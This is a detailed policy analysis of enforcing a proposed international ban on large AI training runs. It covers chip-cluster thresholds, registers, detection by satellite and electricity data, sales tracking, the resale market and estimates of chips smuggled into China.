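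Mueller, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites as the strongest skeptic, makes a more fundamental criticism. Mueller argues that AI hardware is just distributed computing, so controlling it would mean controlling all computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. This would be right if any collection of ordinary computers could train a leading model, but training one currently takes thousands of fast chips. A ban can succeed without controlling every processor if a hidden project of that size is expensive and likely to be discovered. However, the paper warns that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

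### Gaming cards

The best gaming cards come close to older data-center chips. The RTX 4090 has a higher TPP than the A100, and the RTX 5090 has 42 percent of the H100's. These scores overstate how fast the gaming cards are for training, because their highest ratings depend on less precise arithmetic than developers normally use for it. Codesota lists the RTX 5090 at 209.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 21 percent of the H100's speed. MIRI's draft doesn't specify which rating to use. A covered cluster would take 38 RTX 5090s under the higher rating and 76 under the lower one.

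Gaming cards are also harder to combine. They have less memory than an H100, the memory is slower, and the recent ones lack Nvidia's fast direct links between chips. They can run small and medium-sized models well, but a large training run on them would spend much of its time moving data.

Consumer graphics cards would be difficult for a ban to cover mainly because there are so many of them. Manufacturers sell tens of millions a year, most of them much weaker than the RTX 5090. Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents excludes all of these cards. Each million RTX 5090s would add between 210,000 and 420,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 to 2 percent of that total, spread across a million homes.

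Registering every card would mean monitoring the property of people who only play games. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally undesirable even if they could. Their draft avoids such monitoring because even the duty to watch sales wouldn't normally apply to a single RTX 5090, which is below one H100-equivalent. A full exemption for gaming cards would be simpler but would let someone fill a warehouse with them. American export law relies partly on how a manufacturer markets a chip, but marketing indicates little about where a used card is ten years later.

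The capacity limit is a sensible compromise, but taken literally it covers some harmless places. An internet café with forty RTX 5090s would be a covered cluster, since the cards are in one building and someone could repurpose them. The memory limit makes such cases more common, because even a hundred cheaper cards with 16 gigabytes each have 1,600 gigabytes in total, well above the limit, although they may be very slow by data-center standards.

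Rahman describes the memory limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive type in data-center chips, but the proposed treaty text refers only to "accelerator memory". That wording might cover even some office equipment. Apple has sold desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory that the graphics processor can use, and three of them would exceed the limit. Restricting the text to high-bandwidth memory would exclude these computers and still cover the V100 and A100. Gaming cards use a cheaper type of memory, so they would then count only by speed, and the drafters would have to check how much this exemption helps someone who gathers them in secret.

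### Whether 16 is too low

Sixteen H100s are a tiny amount of hardware by leading developers' standards. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 of these chips would need about 1,000 years to repeat Grok 4's training and 2,000 years to perform 10^27 FLOP. A critic could reasonably ask why inspectors should spend time on a laboratory with 20 chips when the danger is in data centers with 100,000.

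One reason for the limit of 16 H100s is the Strict Threshold. If the parties forbid training above 10^24 FLOP, they can't ignore a cluster of 1,000 H100s, which could break the rule in 12 days. A higher ceiling on training would justify a proportionally higher limit on cluster size. At 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling among the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, a cluster would need 16,000 H100s to reach the ceiling in two years. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much training is dangerous, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows. They set the ceiling low because one that is too high could be catastrophic.

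They also expect the danger level to fall as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly rate they cite, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 after a little over six years. Sixteen H100s could then train it in two years. If the limit were 1,000 H100s, an undeclared cluster could train it in the same time after two and a half years of progress. The lower limit would therefore add almost four years of delay, a substantial benefit if the research restrictions don't fully stop algorithmic progress.

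Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. That is almost two years of average progress. Inspectors might not notice a similar invention until someone had used it, and a low limit provides some protection in the meantime.

If algorithms continued to improve threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below a single H100 within three years to give the same protection, and later to consumer hardware. The draft therefore depends on stopping most research into better algorithms. The 16-chip limit is probably stricter than necessary for today's systems if the research restrictions work, but it only delays the problem if they fail completely.

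The low limit therefore makes most sense as insurance against a partial failure. For a halt of a few years, governments could justify starting with a higher limit, perhaps in the hundreds, and concentrating inspectors on the sites that could do the most harm. During a halt lasting decades or a permanent ban, slow progress would have more time to accumulate, so the limit would have to fall over time.

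### Running models on a small cluster

These calculations all concern training, and arithmetic speed is a poorer guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each one the chips have to read the model's weights from memory, so they often wait for data instead of calculating. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but SemiAnalysis lists it with 76 percent more memory and 43 percent faster memory access. Under MIRI's original definition, the two would count as equal.

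Epoch AI introduced an alternative measure, the Inference Performance Index, in November 2026. The index compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as by speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that performance in running models can improve much more than arithmetic speed does.

Rahman's memory limit would partly correct for this by lowering the number of H200s allowed in an undeclared cluster from 16 to 9. But it covers only the amount of memory, not how fast the chips can read it. The American rule of January 2026 does cover memory speed, though only for single chips.

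Even with a better measure, the limit would be too high to prevent people from using existing models. The largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits into the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on sixteen H100s. Anyone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size could therefore run them. Scher and colleagues accepted this for the models of August 2025, but they write that a model able to automate AI research would require controls on inference as well as training, and that these controls would be more invasive.

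## Finding and registering the chips

Once a ban sets a limit on cluster size, owners know which chips to declare. Governments then have to compile the declarations into a register and search for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues divide this work into two tasks in an appendix to their draft. Each state has to find the clusters on its own territory, where it can search buildings and demand company records. Other states then have to confirm that it hasn't missed or hidden any. The second task is harder because the government best placed to find the chips may be hiding them.

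### What the register contains

Article V of MIRI's draft requires each state to submit a register of its covered clusters to the Coalition Technical Body. For the chips in each cluster, the register gives:

- their location
- their type
- their number
- their serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available
- the connections between them

Knowing how chips are connected helps inspectors judge which ones count as one cluster and how large a model they could train together. Before anyone moves AI chips, even within the country, a state must also give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer. Without such a rule, an owner could show inspectors the same chips at two sites.

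The draft's list does not include the chips' owner or user. An earlier MIRI report, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describes a register in which owners record the chips they hold and each sale requires an update. This would make it easier to track chips after a sale. Scher and Thiergart also suggest registering large data centers that have no AI chips but could hold them later. They estimate that if registration started at one megawatt, enough to power about 1,000 H100s, this list would have thousands to tens of thousands of entries.

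Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit each declared site and look for a random sample of the chips on the list, rather than examine every chip. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 percent of the time. If only 0.1 percent were missing, the same chance of detection would require a sample of about 3,000. Inspectors would also need a reliable way to identify each chip. Ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a capable government, which could put a missing chip's number on another chip.

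### How a state would find its own chips

The search begins by requiring everyone with a cluster above the limit to declare it to the national authorities. This should quickly account for most of the chips, since the five hyperscalers that own them have little chance of hiding their largest data centers.

Officials would then compare the declarations with sales records from the previous few years. They would collect the records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from companies that build chips into servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. If a company bought 2,000 chips and declared 1,200, officials would ask about the other 800. The company might have resold them, left them in a warehouse or installed them at an undeclared site.

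Interviews can help find an unregistered data center. Building one involves electricians, cooling technicians, hardware vendors and many others, some of whom will remember it. Inspectors then visit the suspected site. Server racks and their cooling equipment are easy to recognize from inside a building, even when the outside looks ordinary.

For the smallest clusters, Scher and colleagues rely more on police methods, such as officers posing as buyers or sellers of chips. They also propose monitoring repair shops and smuggling networks.

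They rate each method for five cluster sizes, from 16 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table gives the sizes for which they consider the main methods very useful, first for a state searching its own territory and then for foreign governments checking its work.

| Method | Search at home | Check by other states |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory declaration | 16 and above | 16 and above |
| Sales records | 1,000 and above | 16 and above |
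| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | somewhat useful at best |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity data | somewhat useful at best | 10,000 and above |
| Whistleblowers | somewhat useful at best | 16 and above |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | not useful |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |

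Scher and colleagues based these ratings on judgment rather than trials, and some are hard to justify. For small clusters, they rate sales records as more useful to foreign governments than to national authorities, even though they expect foreign inspectors to see only samples of the records. They also rate declarations as very useful to foreign governments for clusters of every size. A declaration gives foreign inspectors a list to check, but it can't show that the list is complete.

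### The timetable

Scher and colleagues propose finding the largest clusters first. Their deadlines closely follow the time that a cluster of each size would need to reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP:

| Deadline | Clusters found by then (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the lower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | above 10,000 | 28 hours |
| Day 10 | above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | above 100 | 117 days |
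| Year 2 | above 16 | 2 years |

On the first day, national officials and foreign inspectors go to the major data centers to stop anyone from removing chips. Over the next nine days, the authorities trace sales through server vendors, interview construction and maintenance workers, and inspect suspicious sites. By day 100, they have extended the search to startups and research organizations. They spend the rest of the two years looking for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

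A determined owner of a cluster near the top of its size range could complete a forbidden run before the deadline for finding the cluster. A cluster of 5,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in just over two days, but the authorities would have until day 10 to find it. A cluster of 900 would need 13 days, and its deadline would be day 100. However, a run of barely 10^24 FLOP would be small by current standards.

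The first deadlines are realistic only if governments start work before the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues assume governments will already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents. In 2025, Scher and Thiergart knew of no central tracking of existing AI chips beyond public estimates, which are often very uncertain.

If governments meet the early deadlines, they will be monitoring most of the chips long before they have found most of the clusters. Scher and colleagues illustrate this with a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are very large and most are small. They fitted the distribution to data on known AI supercomputers, so it is more reliable for large clusters than for the small ones that would occupy inspectors in the second year.

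The appendix's timetable also conflicts with the treaty text. Article V sets a 120-day deadline for the register and for every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for clusters between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

The two deadlines are partly compatible, because the appendix expects owners to have reported every covered cluster by day 100. States could use the remaining time to find owners who had not complied. But Article V requires states to locate all the clusters, not just to collect declarations. A government that missed a university's 40-chip cluster would be in breach from day 121, even if it were searching in good faith. Rivals would struggle to tell an honest omission from concealment.

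The drafters could fix this by requiring states to submit all declarations by day 120 and setting later deadlines for the search. In their notes on Article V, Scher and colleagues consider a staged requirement, with 10 days for clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for those above 10,000. They worry that staging would give states more opportunities to hide chips. That risk seems smaller if every owner must still declare at the start and only the deadline for finding violators is later.

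### What other governments could check

Domestic searches do little to expose a secret project that the government itself wants to hide. The government can order a company to leave chips off the register or tell its police not to investigate a site. The United States and China would therefore each need evidence that the other could not easily control.

Scher and colleagues want both countries' intelligence services to start gathering that evidence before the agreement takes effect. After that, foreign inspectors would check samples of sales records and accompany officials during major chip transfers. They could also demand to see suspicious sites, in what arms-control treaties call challenge inspections.

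Such access has precedents. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites the inspections that the United States and Russia conducted at each other's nuclear facilities from 2011, up to 18 a year. A chip agreement would need far more inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide, and many more data centers than that could hold a covered cluster.

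Inspectors also have to look for undeclared space inside declared buildings. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking facility designs. For a data center, inspectors would compare the plans with the building to make sure it has no hidden rooms for extra chips.

Whistleblowers are especially valuable because they can reveal what a government is hiding from foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully compartmentalized state project would employ many people, and that some would probably come forward in a world worried enough about AI to sign such a treaty. They rate whistleblowing as equally useful for clusters of every size. Koopmanschap and Barten are less optimistic about small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. A project with 20 carefully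 chosen staff is much less likely to produce a whistleblower than one with 2,000, particularly in a country that punishes whistleblowers' families.

### Satellite images and electricity data

Foreign governments can photograph a site from space without anyone's permission. The chips aren't visible in the photographs, so governments look for the equipment that supports them. Epoch AI identifies data centers by a combination of cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is especially useful because analysts can estimate a site's power capacity from the number and size of its fans. For a Google data center in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

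The method becomes less effective as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the equipment needed at three sizes:

- **10,000 H100-equivalents** use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling towers or chillers. The site itself may cover only 2,000 square meters. Just 3 percent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so the equipment looks out of place.
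- **1,000 H100-equivalents** can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- **100 H100-equivalents** fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them. Their main evidence is an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. They acknowledge that their limit relies on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

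The limit may also be too optimistic for some large buildings. Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious external cooling fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

More efficient chips also raise the limit, because analysts detect heat and power rather than the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of computing equipment. That is about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 10-megawatt site with the same hardware could hold nearly 12,000.

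Public researchers have located a large part of the world's AI chips. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 15 percent of global AI computing capacity. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and about 44 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The estimate for December 3 was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. If a small research group can do this, governments should be able to find most of the largest sites quickly.

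Epoch AI usually learns about a data center from company announcements, news reports or other databases before looking for it in satellite images, so its work doesn't show that satellites can find a site whose owner wants to hide it. For example, it found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, after a newspaper reported that they were in the area. But it sometimes finds sites by chance, as when researchers looking for a Meta data center in Ohio noticed others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

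The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to discovering data centers but better for checking claims about known sites. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. Images from that month showed that workers had not finished the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

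Coverage is also weakest in China, where the United States would most need it. Only three of the 86 sites are there, which Globaia's *The Build-out* attributes to the limits of open sources. Chinese substations are often inside buildings, which removes one of the usual clues. Epoch AI still managed to study Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated its capacity at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, or roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is ten times the detection limit.

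Electricity records can help confirm that a suspected site is a data center. A data center uses a large, steady amount of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar patterns. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors visit such places, including every aluminum smelter, to check that nobody had converted them into data centers.

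Lowering the size limit sharply increases the number of sites inspectors must visit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Inspectors could visit every data center above 10 megawatts within months. The estimate for those above 0.1 megawatts leaves out the millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity as a 100-chip cluster.

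An operator can avoid the utility's meters by generating electricity on site, but that may produce other evidence. Aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when the company had permits for only 15. A secret project could bury its equipment, and investigators would then need seismic or acoustic sensors close to the site. These sensors are useful for confirming a suspected location but not for searching a whole country. A careful builder could also dampen the vibrations.

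### What a hidden cluster could do

A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the approximate limit of detection, would reach MIRI's Strict Threshold in about 1.2 days. At half its peak speed it performs about 10^19 FLOP per second, so to match the training of Grok 4 it would need:

5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 50 million seconds, or about 1.6 years

A government relying only on satellites and electricity data therefore couldn't enforce MIRI's threshold. In a year, a cluster just below the detection limit could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some 300 times the permitted maximum. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of their paper, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as the largest necessary computation requires more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A violator who can wait longer needs fewer chips. Running continuously through a ten-year halt, the same cluster could perform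 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and developers seldom disclose the size of their training runs, so the current record may be much higher. At half its peak speed, Colossus 2 could perform 10^28 FLOP in about 11 weeks. The hidden cluster would need more than 30 years for the same run. If superintelligence requires that much computation, the detection limit provides a large safety margin. But if algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the same task would take about 4 × 10^25 FLOP after five years, and the cluster could complete it in seven weeks.

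Koopmanschap and Barten consider it difficult but not impossible to hide a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site could repeat Grok 4's training in two months and perform 10^28 FLOP in a little over three years.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart expect searches for secret data centers to be of limited use because a government could too easily build one or mix AI chips with other computers. They think searching might work if a ban only had to monitor sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. For smaller sites, they recommend tracking the chips from the factory to a declared data center. Inspectors can begin at the factories, since fewer than 20 make the most advanced chips. Baker and colleagues add that tracking records remain useful when a developer divides the chips among many small clusters, which makes each site harder to detect.

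Inspectors can't follow chips that left the factory years ago, but they can compare sales with what they find:

missing chips = chips sold − chips counted in declared facilities − chips certified as destroyed − chips that small owners may lawfully keep

Comparing the number of chips sold with the number inspectors can account for can reveal that chips are missing before anyone knows where to look. If Nvidia sold 7 million chips and inspectors could account for only 6.8 million, they would know that 200,000 were missing even if every satellite image looked normal. They could then use the missing chips' serial numbers to identify the last recorded buyers.

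Public data already narrow the search. Epoch AI attributed about 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

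That limit is less secure than it looks, because ownership data don't show where the chips are. A government could take 50,000 chips from a well-known company and falsify the company's declaration, and Epoch AI's data would still attribute the chips to the company. Investigators could detect the diversion only by counting the company's chips in person. Tracking sales therefore reduces the need to search for buildings but not the need to inspect them.

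Each side would also have to trust some records that the other controls. China would need access to Nvidia's sales records, and the United States would need access to Huawei's. Purchases of other equipment offer a partial check, because data centers need many specialized components besides chips. Baker and colleagues suggest using the public statements and private documents of their suppliers to find undeclared sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* also recommends financial investigations like those that catch money launderers who split a large payment into many small ones. An organization that bought chips in small batches through several companies might evade a sales limit but still leave a recognizable pattern of payments.

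Vendors' records also contain little about what happened to the chips after the first sale. If a later owner went bankrupt and auctioned its chips, investigators would have to trace them through each successive owner's records, and some owners may have kept none.

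## Resale, smuggling and chips missing from the records

Vendors' records are most reliable for chips that are still with their first buyer. Most chips probably were at the end of 2025, because vendors had sold about two-thirds of the stock within the previous year. The older chips are approaching the age at which large companies replace their hardware, and dealers have built a market to resell them.

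### How chips leave their first owners

Many used chips come from upgrades. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, and newer chips do more work for the same electricity. A company with no spare power in its data center can therefore get more computing by replacing chips that still work.

Older chips still matter to a ban. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that developers have trained leading models on each recent generation of chips for about four years. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still used mainly Hopper chips such as the H100.

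Some sellers offer whole installations. According to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*, one listing included 9,600 A100s in 300 racks. At half their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's Strict Threshold, in about eight days.

More often, a broker finds the buyers, or a refurbisher tests and repairs the hardware before selling it. Repair shops also bring broken chips back into use. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation across Asia, found independent shops that salvage components from the dead circuit boards of banned Nvidia processors. Bankruptcies could release chips too, since creditors may sell a failed company's hardware to several buyers.

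In July 2026 Compute Exchange, which already brokered AI chip rentals, opened a marketplace for used hardware, mainly H100s and A100s. Requests have ranged from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). The company did not say how many requests led to sales, but even the smallest request would exceed the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft.

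The resale market is still small compared with the market for new chips. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) values the chips that upgrades displaced in 2025 and 2026 at $4.2 billion. Dealers like Standard Mobile benefit if the market looks large, but its estimate is still only about 4 percent of what Nvidia earned from AI computing hardware in the single fiscal year ending in January 2025.

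### How resale weakens a register

Resale removes the independent evidence that would expose a dishonest owner, although an honest buyer would still declare the chips. If a company sells 9,600 chips through a broker to 150 buyers, 64 chips each, none of the new owners appear in Nvidia's records.

Chips become harder to trace with each sale. If investigators can trace 90 percent of chips through any one change of owner, they can trace 81 percent of the chips that have changed hands twice and 73 percent of those that have changed hands three times. The 90 percent is only an illustration, but the share falls with each sale at any rate below 100 percent, because one missing record prevents investigators from tracing a chip to any later owner.

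Refurbishment can also make records inaccurate. If a technician moves chips from one server to another, the server's serial number no longer shows which chips are inside. A chip that its owner wrote off as broken may return to service on a different circuit board. MIRI's draft therefore forbids anyone to salvage or resell parts from broken AI chips without express permission.

### What used and rented chips cost

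Dealers seldom publish what buyers paid for used chips, so rental prices are better evidence of what older hardware is worth. Rental prices fell in 2025 and rose for much of 2026.

In CITP Blog's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University reported that the rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to about $2.50. Silicon Data's price index put it at $2.10 on December 17, 2025, and the rent for an A100 at $1.35. Kshirsagar doubted that the resale market could absorb many old chips, because buyers need power, cooling and expertise, and the companies that have them are mostly the ones with old chips to sell. Kshirsagar also expected newer chips to make the H100 uneconomical to run in data centers short of power.

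This had not happened by September 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that the H100's rent on Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, had risen 22 percent in a month, apparently because companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips were renting old ones. At $3.28 an hour, an H100 rented out all year would bring in about $28,700, nearly the price of a new one.

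The next month, advertised H100 rents were 29 percent higher than an index of rents actually paid, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| December 17, 2025 | $2.10 | Silicon Data index |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | index of transactions |
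| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | median of 36 advertised rents |

Some of the apparent rise since December may therefore come from comparing different indexes, but this does not affect Ornn's increase between August and September. The shortage may also be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply.

Purchase prices are even less certain. In April 2026 Standard Mobile Company priced a used A100 at $2,800 to $4,500. Another marketplace, Stoa, gives an indicative price of $9,490 on its home page, *The market behind AI hardware*, though this may be for unused chips. The eBay listing works out at $6,250 per A100, including the rest of the supercomputer. A government that valued the stock from one dealer's list could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

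AI chips cost much more in China than in the United States because American export controls limit the supply. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reported in June that the price of five-year-old A100 servers had tripled to as much as $82,000. Servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips rose even more in price. They cost 4 million yuan, or roughly $570,000, around the end of 2025. Six months later the price had more than doubled, according to *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026), which relays the Financial Times' interviews with Chinese chip traders. By late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026).

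### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of this trade. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

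Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the quantity of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

For diversion, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases make up most of the total:

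- American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware, which Epoch AI converts to about 141,000 H100-equivalents.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI puts the missing 50,000 at about 111,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China.

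Epoch AI reduces the alleged total to allow for false reports and failed shipments, then increases it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that journalists and officials detect about 25 percent of the trade, with a 90 percent range from 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives 60 percent as the upper end. Studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, which put detection at 25 and 33 percent, influenced this assumption. Its median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

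The detection rate accounts for much of that range. A median of 530,000 at 25 percent detection implies that about 130,000 H100-equivalents of detected smuggling reached China. The same detected amount would imply a total of 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10 percent, and about 165,000 if it were 80 percent.

To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplies the number of Chinese vendors by the number of chips each sells. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found about 70 to 100 vendors in 2024. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 for that year and 20 to 200 for 2025. It generally assumes a vendor sells between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Some buyers import chips without a vendor, so it assumes vendors handle about 82 percent of the trade. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

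The final figure is a weighted average of the two distributions, with more weight on diversion, where the evidence includes specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the resale estimate. Both distributions include a few very large values, and averaging raises the median. The agreement between the two methods adds less confidence than it would if their sources were independent, because both rely heavily on investigative journalism and share some cases.

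Earlier estimates were lower but compatible. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of CNAS made one for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of the publication ChinaTalk extended it through 2025. The table gives median estimates, with 90 percent intervals in the last column.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | Interval, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
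| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

Much of the difference comes from the mix of smuggled chips. Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved more H100s and H200s in 2024, and more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2025, than the earlier estimates included. The three estimates aren't independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's resale method follows the CNAS model. In their draft, Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s, which is consistent with the other estimates.

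No comparable estimate exists for 2026. Epoch AI suggests that recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow, and the rise in Chinese prices is consistent with that. But prices would also rise if demand grew faster than supply.

A register could still include smuggled chips. Selling them within China is legal, so the Chinese government could order their owners to declare them. The United States would have trouble checking those declarations, because American sales records place the chips in other countries. If Epoch AI is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's computing capacity.

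### What a register that misses 1 or 3 percent leaves out

Suppose the worldwide register misses 1 percent of the stock of chips, or 3 percent, the share that smugglers may have taken to China.

The table shows how long the missing chips would take to reach the Strict Threshold if someone combined them all in one working cluster and each H100-equivalent performed 10^15 operations per second. It covers the stock at the end of 2025 and the projected stock at the end of 2026. The last column gives the time needed to match the training of Grok 4.

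| Stock | Share missed | H100-equivalents missed | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1% | 200,000 | 83 minutes | 29 days |
| 20 million | 3% | 600,000 | 28 minutes | 10 days |
| 53 million | 1% | 530,000 | 31 minutes | 11 days |
| 53 million | 3% | 1.6 million | 10 minutes | 4 days |

Few people could gather so many chips. The missing chips would belong to many owners, most of whom would not know each other. Buying 200,000 H100s at Stoa's indicative price of $25,860 would cost about $5.2 billion, and an order that size would attract attention. Each H100 uses 700 watts, so the chips alone would need 140 megawatts, about 14 times the power of the smallest data centers that analysts can reliably find from space. Owners would also have scrapped some of the missing chips without keeping a record.

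However, a defector with just 5 percent of the 200,000 chips would have 10,000, enough to pass the Strict Threshold in little more than a day at a site that satellites could miss. Smuggled chips are often already in sizable groups. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000.

Governments are best placed to combine missing chips, because they can order the owners to hand them over and can supply a building and power to run them. If 1 percent of chips, or 200,000, are missing from the records, they are therefore much less dangerous spread across thousands of small businesses than in a country whose government wants to break the ban.

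### What announcing a ban would do to the market

The American rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies showed how quickly owners of AI chips can respond to a restriction. The government issued the rule on November 16, 2026, to stop those companies from renting chips they could not import (Haslam, 2026, *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*).

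Ten days later, sellers were reportedly offering thousands of B300s. The firm GPU Mart attributed the surge to the rule (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A vendor in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post about customers in Russia and Iran. Chips that leave one country because of a restriction can end up in places where inspectors have even less access.

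By early December, the rent for a B300 in China had risen almost 10 percent since mid-November, while the American rent had fallen from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). Chinese traders had run out of B300 servers, so buyers were turning to H200s, H100s and A100s.

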